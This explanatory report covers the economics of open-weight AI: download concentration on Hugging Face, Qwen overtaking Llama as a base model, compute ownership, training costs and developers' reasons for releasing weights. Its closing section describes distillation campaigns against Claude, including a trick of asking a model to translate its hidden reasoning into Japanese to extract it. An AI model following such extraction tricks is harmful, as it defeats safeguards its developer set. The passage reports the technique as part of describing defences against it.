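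LoRA's small corrections also limit how much a model can learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming and mathematics, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. At the usual low ranks, the model trained with LoRA learned substantially less but kept more of its other skills. Full fine-tuning made changes with ranks 10 to 100 times as high as the ranks developers usually choose for LoRA. An adapter is therefore well suited to a house style or a fixed type of document, but less suited to a large body of new knowledge.

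The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 became much better at mathematics, but only because DeepSeek had already built a stronger model for them to learn from. Developers who adapt models still depend on whoever trains the strong ones, so the number of such suppliers matters.

### Two measures of concentration

Researchers who study open models usually write the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, the index is

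0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If the largest developer then split into two with 25% each, the index would fall to 0.255. Because the index squares each share, small developers barely affect it.

The Gini coefficient compares the shares of everyone in the market, from 0 if all are equal to nearly 1 if one developer has everything. If four developers each have a quarter of downloads, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 96 hobbyists then take 2% of downloads between them, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls slightly, to 0.24, but the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.94, even though the four large developers still have 98% of downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is therefore more useful for judging who could exploit a dominant position.

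### Five years of Hugging Face downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to trace 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. Most of its comparisons also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, which come largely from software that fetches them automatically. For example, a popular program for running models downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model, whenever its developers test a change.

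| Period | Popular new models | Who gained | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late 2022 | Models that classify or search text and images | Google, Meta and OpenAI, with 40% to 60% of downloads | At its highest |
| Late 2022 to early 2024 | Image generators | Volunteers and online groups | Falling steeply |
| Late 2024 to August 2025 | Reasoning models; models that handle text, images and video | DeepSeek, Qwen and groups that repackage models | Rising again |

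In 2021 the index had values of about 0.3 and 0.6, one for developers and the other for countries. Longpre and colleagues do not make clear which is which, but 0.6 is very probably the value for countries. If three developers have 60% of downloads between them, the developers' index cannot exceed 0.36, whereas an American share of around 77% would alone bring the countries' index to 0.6.

The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 shifted downloads away from the largest developers and companies. Thousands of people made LoRA adapters that each taught the model a particular artistic style, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

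Google, Meta and OpenAI had only a marginal share of downloads by 2025, and none was among the ten most-downloaded developers of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The shares of those ten put the concentration index between 0.046 and 0.057, about the same as in a market with 20 equal developers. That would make open models far less concentrated than cloud computing or chips.

But lmstudio-community, the largest name on the list with 16.4% of downloads, trains no base models. It converts other developers' models into formats that run well on personal computers. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for more than 22% of downloads. These repackagers are useful, since few people could run a large model in the form its developer publishes. They also decide which models become easy to run, and how soon. Counting them as independent developers makes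 the market look more varied than it is, because they all depend on other developers' models. DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads under their own names, excluding repackaged copies of their models.

In the same records, the share of downloads going to models whose developers had disclosed available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues measured this on 2,875 popular models that account for half of all downloads. Part of the fall may come from a change in what people download, since the older text classifiers often used well-known public datasets. Someone who adapts a model today usually cannot find out what its developer trained it on, and so has to discover its gaps and biases by testing.

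### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 models, all of them language models released since ChatGPT. Its count of derivatives shows most clearly which models people choose to build on. The count relies on developers labelling the base model they used, and it excludes copies merely converted for local use and models with five downloads or fewer.

Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, soon after the release of Llama 3.1, and had dropped to 11% by February 2026. Over roughly the same period, Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

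The choice of base model has become more concentrated since Llama led. Qwen's 69% share alone adds 0.48 to the index (0.69 squared). When Llama peaked at 44%, the whole index could have been at most about 0.40, and only if a second developer also had 44%. February 2026 was an unusually good month for Qwen because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5, but Qwen had supplied at least 40% of new derivatives since May 2025.

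The number of derivatives depends on what one counts. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when including every model that mentions Qwen in its labels. In August, Alibaba claimed over 300,000, while Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. The 151,448 figure is 4.7 times Hugging Face's count for Llama, according to the platform's summer report as quoted by Constellation Research. That ratio implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives.

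Downloads followed the same course a little later. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025 and had 942 million by March 2026, against 476 million. Lambert and Brand also added up downloads by the region where each developer has its headquarters:

| Region | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
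| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in model downloads in late July 2025. Longpre and colleagues found a narrow lead for the year to August 2025, with 17.1% of downloads for China and 15.8% for the United States. Hugging Face put China's share at 41% over a slightly later year. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from models without a clear nationality. Individuals and online groups accounted for 57.6% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count, and excluding them raises China's share to 40%.

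Meta's share fell most steeply on OpenRouter, from 37.4% of open-weight tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. However, OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so the zero means that no Llama model made the top ten, though some customers must still have been using one.

Meta contributed to this by releasing no successor to Llama 4 for sixteen months. Alibaba meanwhile offered models of nearly every size. Six small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads in February 2026 as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. DeepSeek did best among the largest models, with 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters.

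Many American companies now start from Chinese models too. Most of the American open-weight releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were built on one, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report. But the count includes models that a company had only quantized, converted or adjusted for its own hardware. The chipmaker AMD, for instance, published many converted models of this size but no original ones. The count is therefore better evidence of which large models American companies wanted to run than of how many companies had developed something new from them. American originals included Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

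### What a download measures

Hugging Face records a download when a program requests certain files belonging to a model. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, explains that this avoids counting a model several times when its weights are split across several files. The count doesn't distinguish a person who wants to use the model from a script that fetches it every night.

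Download counts are a poor measure of influence on AI. In the first seven months of 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads on Hugging Face. It is a tiny model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them by meaning. All of Meta's models together had about a seventh as many, with 227 million downloads for the year by mid-August, according to Hugging Face data reported by Fortune (2026). Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026.

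Downloads are also extremely uneven. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had never reached 200 downloads. The site has almost 3 million models, so 1.5% is still about 44,000. Most of the rest are probably experiments, duplicates and student projects, so the uneven downloads are weak evidence of whether a few companies control the useful models.

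Model size distorts the download totals even more. Among models of known size, those under a billion parameters had 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion had 1%. Small models take little compute to run or to include in automated tests, so their download counts grow quickly. Qwen's lead in downloads therefore comes largely from models that could not replace a closed frontier model in difficult work, rather than from the large ones that could.

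Download counts can also understate heavy commercial use of a model. The hospital in Magdeburg could have downloaded its Llama model once and served all its users from that copy. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies also keep their own copies, and that some users download from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Lambert and Brand still consider the broad trends reliable because downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter's token counts all moved in the same direction. That is reasonable for the shift from Llama to Qwen, which appears in all three, but the size of Qwen's lead is much less certain. Derivatives are better evidence than downloads, since someone had to make each one, though spam inflated one month's figures in 2024 even after filtering.

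Counting the scientific papers that use each type of model provides a check that automated traffic cannot affect. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one. Researchers often need to inspect or change a model's parameters, so this ratio would not hold for businesses.

### A dominant base that anyone can copy

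Control over existing models has spread, because a hospital, an American search company and a Singaporean research programme can each keep and change a copy. But the base model most people start from now comes from Alibaba rather than Mistral or Meta, and control over that starting point is more concentrated than when Llama led.

A 69% share gives Alibaba much less power than it would give the seller of a closed model, because Alibaba cannot withdraw the weights people already have or charge more for them. Chinese developers also mostly release their models without the conditions that Meta attached to Llama. 华尔街见闻 lists 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 81% of them under the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size.

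Alibaba decides what the next Qwen model can do, which languages it handles well and which sizes people can download. It also chooses the training data, which affects tens of thousands of derivatives. Perplexity could retrain R1 because the questions R1 avoided were widely known. A bias that nobody has noticed passes into derivatives unchanged, and such biases are harder to find now that developers disclose less about their training data.

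How much these choices matter depends on how easily developers can switch models. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, because it consists of corrections to that model's parameters. But the training examples and tests, which are usually the expensive part, can be reused. AI Singapore, for example, changed its base model several times in two years. A newcomer can also win users quickly. By spring 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined.

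Others think Qwen's lead will be hard to overturn. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* judged that overtaking it that year "looks impossible overall". The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that whoever supplies the open base model becomes the default for products, tests and training data across many companies. Its *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Western users are still dependent even though the weights are open.

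The figures are consistent with both views. Qwen can keep its lead for years without Alibaba being able to exploit it, as long as other developers keep publishing models nearly as good. If they stopped, Alibaba would be the only source of new open base models.

Some governments do not want to rely on that competition. According to Hugging Face, South Korea has named five groups, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to produce domestic models. A Swiss public consortium trained its own model, Apertus, and published the data and code along with the weights. Training Apertus took about 50,000 times as many chip-hours as the Erlangen hospital needed to adapt Llama.

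## Chips, data centres and other resources that weights do not transfer

Anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek R1, but the download does not include the chips, data centres, training data and staff used to make them. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some critics of "open" AI argue that whoever owns these resources keeps most of the power, however many models developers publish. They are largely right about who can train the next frontier model and run the most copies of the current one, but their argument is weaker about who can use an existing model.

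### The case that openness leaves power where it is

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, made the best-known version of this argument, and Nature later published a version titled *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that an open release can let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. They doubt that this does much to redistribute power, for five reasons:

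1. Building a large model takes computing power, carefully prepared data and money that few organisations outside the largest companies have. Even non-commercial projects usually lease their computing power from those companies.
2. The builder makes the most important choices about the model, which Widder and colleagues call "editorial", before anyone else can use it.
3. Running a large model for many people is expensive, so permission to reuse it is worth most to those who can afford that.
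4. Companies that release models benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements and get to set the standards that others follow.
5. The same companies point to openness when they lobby for exemptions from regulation, which helps them keep their position.

Widder and colleagues conclude that openness is necessary for a level playing field but far from sufficient. They think openness could concentrate power further if there are no checks on the largest technology companies. They take no position on whether openness is good in general.

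Meta's history partly supports the fourth point. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 letter that Meta expected to use the tools outsiders built for Llama. But Meta could not keep those tools to itself, and llama.cpp now runs models from Meta's Chinese competitors.

Widder and colleagues quote an opposing view from Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, who wrote that "We have entered an era of LLM democratization". They argued that small models could be highly effective and that open projects made experiments easy and spread control. Small models have since improved greatly, and DeepSeek built R1 with about 150 employees. Widder and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology companies could build and deploy such systems from start to finish. DeepSeek is a serious exception, although it and its parent had probably spent over $500 million on chips.

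Another reply is that a release can be useful even if the largest developers keep their advantage. The Magdeburg hospital can keep its Llama model whoever owns the world's data centres. Much of the disagreement is about what a counterweight is supposed to do. Protecting users from a supplier that raises prices or cuts them off takes far fewer resources than competing to build the next model.

### Who owns the computing power

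Nvidia still dominates AI chip sales, but Google has become a serious rival with its own design, the TPU. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. This competition doesn't do much for newcomers, because Google already owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's sales are also concentrated, with its four or five largest customers supplying about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected.

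The five largest owners of AI chips are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculated that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, though its data do not cover every chip. Google had around a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three had equal shares of the remaining 36%, the five companies would contribute this much to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

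10,000 × (0.25² + 0.10² + 3 × 0.12²) ≈ 1,160

Including smaller owners would raise the total slightly, but it would stay below 1,800, the level above which US agencies consider a market highly concentrated. By this measure, AI computing power has several strong owners and none that dominates.

The index does not measure how closely these companies are tied to the developers of closed models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes how large technology companies have also bought big, non-controlling stakes in the two developers, partly as a hedge in case their own AI work falls behind.

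The leading developers are starting to build their own data centres, and *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes them as becoming hyperscalers, the industry's term for the largest data-centre companies. Klein also found that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of the economy in the third quarter of 2026, about double the average for 2009 to 2024. Large buyers have reserved much of suppliers' upcoming output. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's commitments alone at $811 billion.

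The best evidence against the critics on this point is that more companies use AI computing power than own it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest probably went to running open-weight models, which a company can host in rented data-centre space.

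That spare capacity may not last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year, while the world total triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI presents this calculation as a naive illustration, since the two companies may not be able to keep growing so fast. But they have already taken over capacity that others could have used. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

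### How clouds can profit from an open release

Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 to their cloud customers within eleven days of its release. The MIT licence let them do this without paying DeepSeek. A company that switches from an OpenAI model on Azure to R1 on Azure changes model developers but still pays Microsoft for computing power.

A free model is useful only to someone with a machine to run it on, so open releases increase demand for machines and can shift revenue from companies that develop models to companies that own chips. This is the clearest way a release can strengthen incumbents, as Widder and colleagues feared. Moonshot AI and Meta have responded by requiring larger hosts of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open to negotiate a separate agreement, which could return some of the revenue to the developer.

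Such a release benefits incumbents more through added revenue than through power over customers. A customer who dislikes Microsoft's price for R1 can get the same model from another host or run it in-house, whereas only a few companies ever sold GPT-5. None of the sources cited here shows how much Microsoft or Amazon earned from R1.

### One server and ten thousand

The same weights can do more for someone with more chips. A reasoning model often does better on a hard problem if it can write more before it answers, and many copies can try the problem at once or share the work. Both approaches use more tokens and therefore more computing power.

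Suppose one organisation has a single server and another has 10,000, and both hold the same open-weight model. Each server can run 200 copies at 50 tokens a second. An attempt at a hard problem takes 100,000 tokens, or about 33 minutes, and a program can check whether the answer is right. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

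1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first organisation can make 200 attempts every 33 minutes, and the second can make 2 million.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average time with one server | Average time with 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.2 years | 3 hours |

Extra servers don't produce answers to easy problems any sooner. The larger organisation solves the hardest problem in the table in an afternoon, while the smaller one would probably give up. A hospital drafting letters is in the first row, and a security team looking for a rare software flaw may be in the third.

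The example makes the larger organisation's advantage look bigger than it often is. Many kinds of work have no program that can recognise a right answer, so someone would have to find the good attempt among millions. Attempts are also not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. And some work has to happen in order. If a fraction f of a job cannot be divided, N servers can speed it up by at most

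1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ N)

With a tenth of the job indivisible, 10,000 servers finish it only about ten times as fast as one.

The smaller organisation could also rent the extra servers. The hardest problem takes around 30,000 server-hours either way, which would cost nearly $500,000 at $16 per server-hour. Since the organisation has the weights, it can run them on any suitable machines, but it would need to find 10,000 available servers. Epoch AI reported that tight supply had raised chip rental prices by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

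Extra computing power is especially useful for developing better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With the same researchers and 10,000 times the computing power, progress would be about 63 times as fast (10,000^0.45). If copies of the AI model did the research instead, 10,000 times as many servers could also supply 10,000 times as much labour, and progress would be 10,000 times as fast. The formula is too simple to trust over such a range, but it shows why the gap between large and small organisations could widen once AI does much of the research. Publishing the weights gives the small organisation an AI researcher it did not have before, but the large one can run many more copies.

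### Cheaper training runs and expensive research

The strongest evidence against the critics is that training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. R1 drew attention to this because its final training runs, including those for V3, cost less than $6 million at rental prices. To compare training runs on different chips, researchers count arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

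V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table converts such totals into rental costs, assuming that an H100 costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Model | Training operations | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $53 million |
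| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under $140 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion |

These costs are rough, and DeepSeek's own figure for V3 is about a fifth higher. The total for GPT-6 Astra, an Epoch AI estimate published by Our World in Data, is the highest in Epoch AI's database. The seven largest training runs with an estimate there all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

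The entry for Claude comes from a disclosure on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published that day, records how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power the company used. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

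In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the total includes reinforcement learning, and worried that the news made AI development harder to control by monitoring large data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

Many companies and most rich countries could afford a $140 million training run. But McCandlish also stressed that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 H100s three months. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about a million H100s or more, so such a run would have needed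 around 3% of its capacity. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Anthropic also needs computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms. A newcomer can avoid the cost of those experiments by copying a published algorithm, but has to run them itself if the algorithm is secret.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3.

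This helps a developer reach today's level later, but the frontier will have moved by then. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the leaders keep to that trend, a developer with fixed computing power falls behind by another factor of 4.3 each year, even if it learns every new algorithm immediately. The Claude disclosure suggests that not all the leaders have kept to the trend.

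Some algorithms also help large developers more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for models that split their parameters into experts. The technique might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A university testing it on a small model could easily conclude that it was hardly worth using.

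Recent progress at OpenAI may come from methods that outsiders don't have. The company published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict text from its own code, where a lower number is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the number fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If new methods caused the change, they have made progress easier for OpenAI, but outsiders will benefit only if they learn or rediscover them. For now, imitating a frontier model after a delay is becoming much cheaper, but there is little sign that leading the field is becoming cheaper too.

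### What the weights cannot show

Even an organisation with plenty of chips cannot learn from the weights alone how a developer made a model. DeepSeek's paper explains how the company made R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples, but the company did not release them or the text it used to train V3-Base. Nobody outside the company can therefore check directly whether the training data contained test questions, copyrighted books or answers from OpenAI's models. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as whether a model can recite a passage word for word, but a model that cannot may still have been trained on it.

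Rebuilding a model is harder still. The Open-R1 project had R1's weights and DeepSeek's paper, but by May 2025 it had reproduced only the distillation step.

Outsiders can train a released model further, as Perplexity did with R1, but they cannot resume the original training from where it stopped. Developers usually do not release the optimizer's running averages, which help determine each change to the parameters, and they have often reduced the size of those changes almost to zero by the end of training. Adding two years of new text requires larger changes again, which may make the model lose some of its old skills. Mixing in the original training text reduces that loss, but most developers do not publish it.

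The Open Source Initiative wrote its definition of open-source AI with these problems in mind. It began a public consultation in 2022 and published the first version in October 2024 (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025).

Ai2's Olmo 3 goes further than the definition, which requires only information about the training data. The institute published the data itself, along with the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A researcher can search the data for a sentence the model produced, or compare checkpoints to find out when it learned a fact. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, add new documents to the original mixture and continue training. Outsiders can also study Olmo 3 as a complete example of how to train a modern model and apply what they learn to their own.

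The Swiss developers of Apertus also published their data and code. They say they removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, which outsiders can check against the published data. They trained the model on Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer, so they did not have to rent computing power from a large cloud company. Apertus therefore partly addresses the first of Widder and colleagues' points, although Alps runs on Nvidia chips.

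Neither project matched the best open-weight models of its time. The largest version of Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the same rule of six operations per parameter and token, which is roughly 1/150 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Widder and colleagues also warn that even with complete documentation, users cannot predict exactly how a model will behave in a particular setting, so they still have to test it. A university with every Apertus file would need about 6 million chip-hours to repeat the training, at a cost of around $12 million.

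## Why developers release weights, and what could stop them

Swiss public money paid for Apertus, but most open-weight models come from companies. A company that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lets rivals copy it needs another way to earn that money back. Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and computing power. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek want customers who would otherwise choose a leading American company, and the French developer Mistral sells help with using its models. China's government also backs open release as national policy. Any of these reasons could disappear. In 2026 some developers tightened their licences, while three American companies published their first open-weight models.

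### Free models that sell chips and computing power

Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models because people need chips to run them. It is betting that customisable AI will increase demand for its hardware and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* describes the 550-billion-parameter version as optimised for NVFP4, a four-bit number format that Nvidia designed for its own chips.

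A small increase in chip sales is enough to justify the expense. If a model cost $200 million and half of the added chip revenue were profit, the release would pay for itself after $400 million of additional sales. Nvidia would have little reason to release models if people ran them mainly on rival chips, or if other developers published so many good models that Nemotron no longer affected chip sales.

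Amazon came to open weights later. In 2025 Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, doubted that anyone could keep publishing expensive models. According to RedMonk, he told analysts, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion total parameters, 55 billion of them active. Customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*.

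People who download Ergo pay Amazon nothing. TrustList's *Ergo* lists the four-bit version at 626 GB, so it would fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Amazon also rents the model out for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It is testing a faster mode on its own Trainium chips, which *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) says produces 2,200 tokens a second, more than five times the standard speed. Amazon would have less reason to publish a successor if most users ran Ergo on rival clouds, or if it could earn more by selling the same customers Anthropic's closed models.

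### Newcomers that need users

For a little-known Chinese developer, by contrast, the problem is that foreign companies may refuse to send data to a server in China, and few will pay a newcomer when they can pay OpenAI. Published weights let these companies try the model cheaply without sending data to China. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" to get people to use its models, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

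This incentive weakens as a developer succeeds. Suppose a newcomer with a closed model would attract 100 customers and earn $10 in profit from each, or $1,000 in total. If it publishes the weights, 1,000 customers use the model, but 800 choose other hosts, and competition cuts the profit on the remaining 200 to $6 each, or $1,200 in total. Once the developer is well known, a closed model might attract 150 customers and earn $1,500, which is more than it would earn by publishing the weights.

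DeepSeek's price rises and preparations to sell shares fit this pattern. So does the clause in Kimi K3's licence that requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

### Selling services

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how developers such as Mistral can also earn money by adapting models for particular customers, hosting them and building agents. Publishing a model advertises these services. For example, a bank that wants to keep its data in-house can pay the developer to install the model on the bank's servers.

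This business is vulnerable because a consultancy can sell the same help without having trained a model. Mistral could also save the cost of training by building its services on someone else's model, which would be tempting if its own fell too far behind. On a private set of software tasks tested by Amazon (2026), Mistral Large 4 scored 39% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 59%. Mistral has responded to commercial pressure partly by restricting business use in some of its licences, as Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up*.

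### State support in China

China treats open-weight models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. RedMonk mentions an $8 billion national fund that helps subsidise companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, argues in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that open models give developing countries low-cost access to frontier capabilities. The article is good evidence of official approval, but it doesn't show whether the models make money.

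Beijing could withdraw that approval if it decided the models were too dangerous or too valuable to give away. In July 2026 Uren described emerging reports that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Uren expects the government to become uneasy as they get better at hacking, because users can easily remove the models' safeguards. No such limit stopped the release of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the People's Daily praised the release three weeks later.

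### Tighter licences and new American models

| Developer | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April and published a version's weights in October |
| Alibaba | Put the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter one |
| Moonshot AI | Required large businesses to display the name of Kimi K2.6, then required larger hosts of K3 to sign a separate agreement |
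| Thinking Machines Lab | Published its first model, Inkling, in July |
| Reflection AI | Published its first model, Beam, with 501 billion total parameters, in October |
| Amazon | Published Ergo in December |

Alderson worries that developers may stop releasing the best open models. Alderson thinks these models restrain prices even for people who never use them, because customers could switch if the leading companies charged much more. Alderson wrote before Meta resumed its large open releases, and the new American models make a complete halt less likely. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection.

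These American models could not yet fully replace the Chinese ones. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three private tests but lost to it on eight of nine public ones. Amazon drew its private tests partly from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo, while Moonshot may have prepared its model for the public tests. Muse Spark Open and Beam each scored less than half as much as Ergo on the private software tasks.

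### How much open models owe to closed ones

Closed developers could also slow the supply of open models by protecting their own models' outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers, but did not publish the evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

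*Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns by September. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. That campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six small models, so 151 million exchanges would be a very large collection, even if many were useless for training.

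The distillers mainly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, which Anthropic normally shows only in summary. In one case, someone asked a model to translate its working memory into Japanese, hoping to obtain the full reasoning. To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference measures the advantage of full reasoning over summaries, not the whole benefit of distillation.

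Anthropic's counts come from its own logs, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. The counts also cannot show which exchanges a developer used in training, or how much its model improved as a result.

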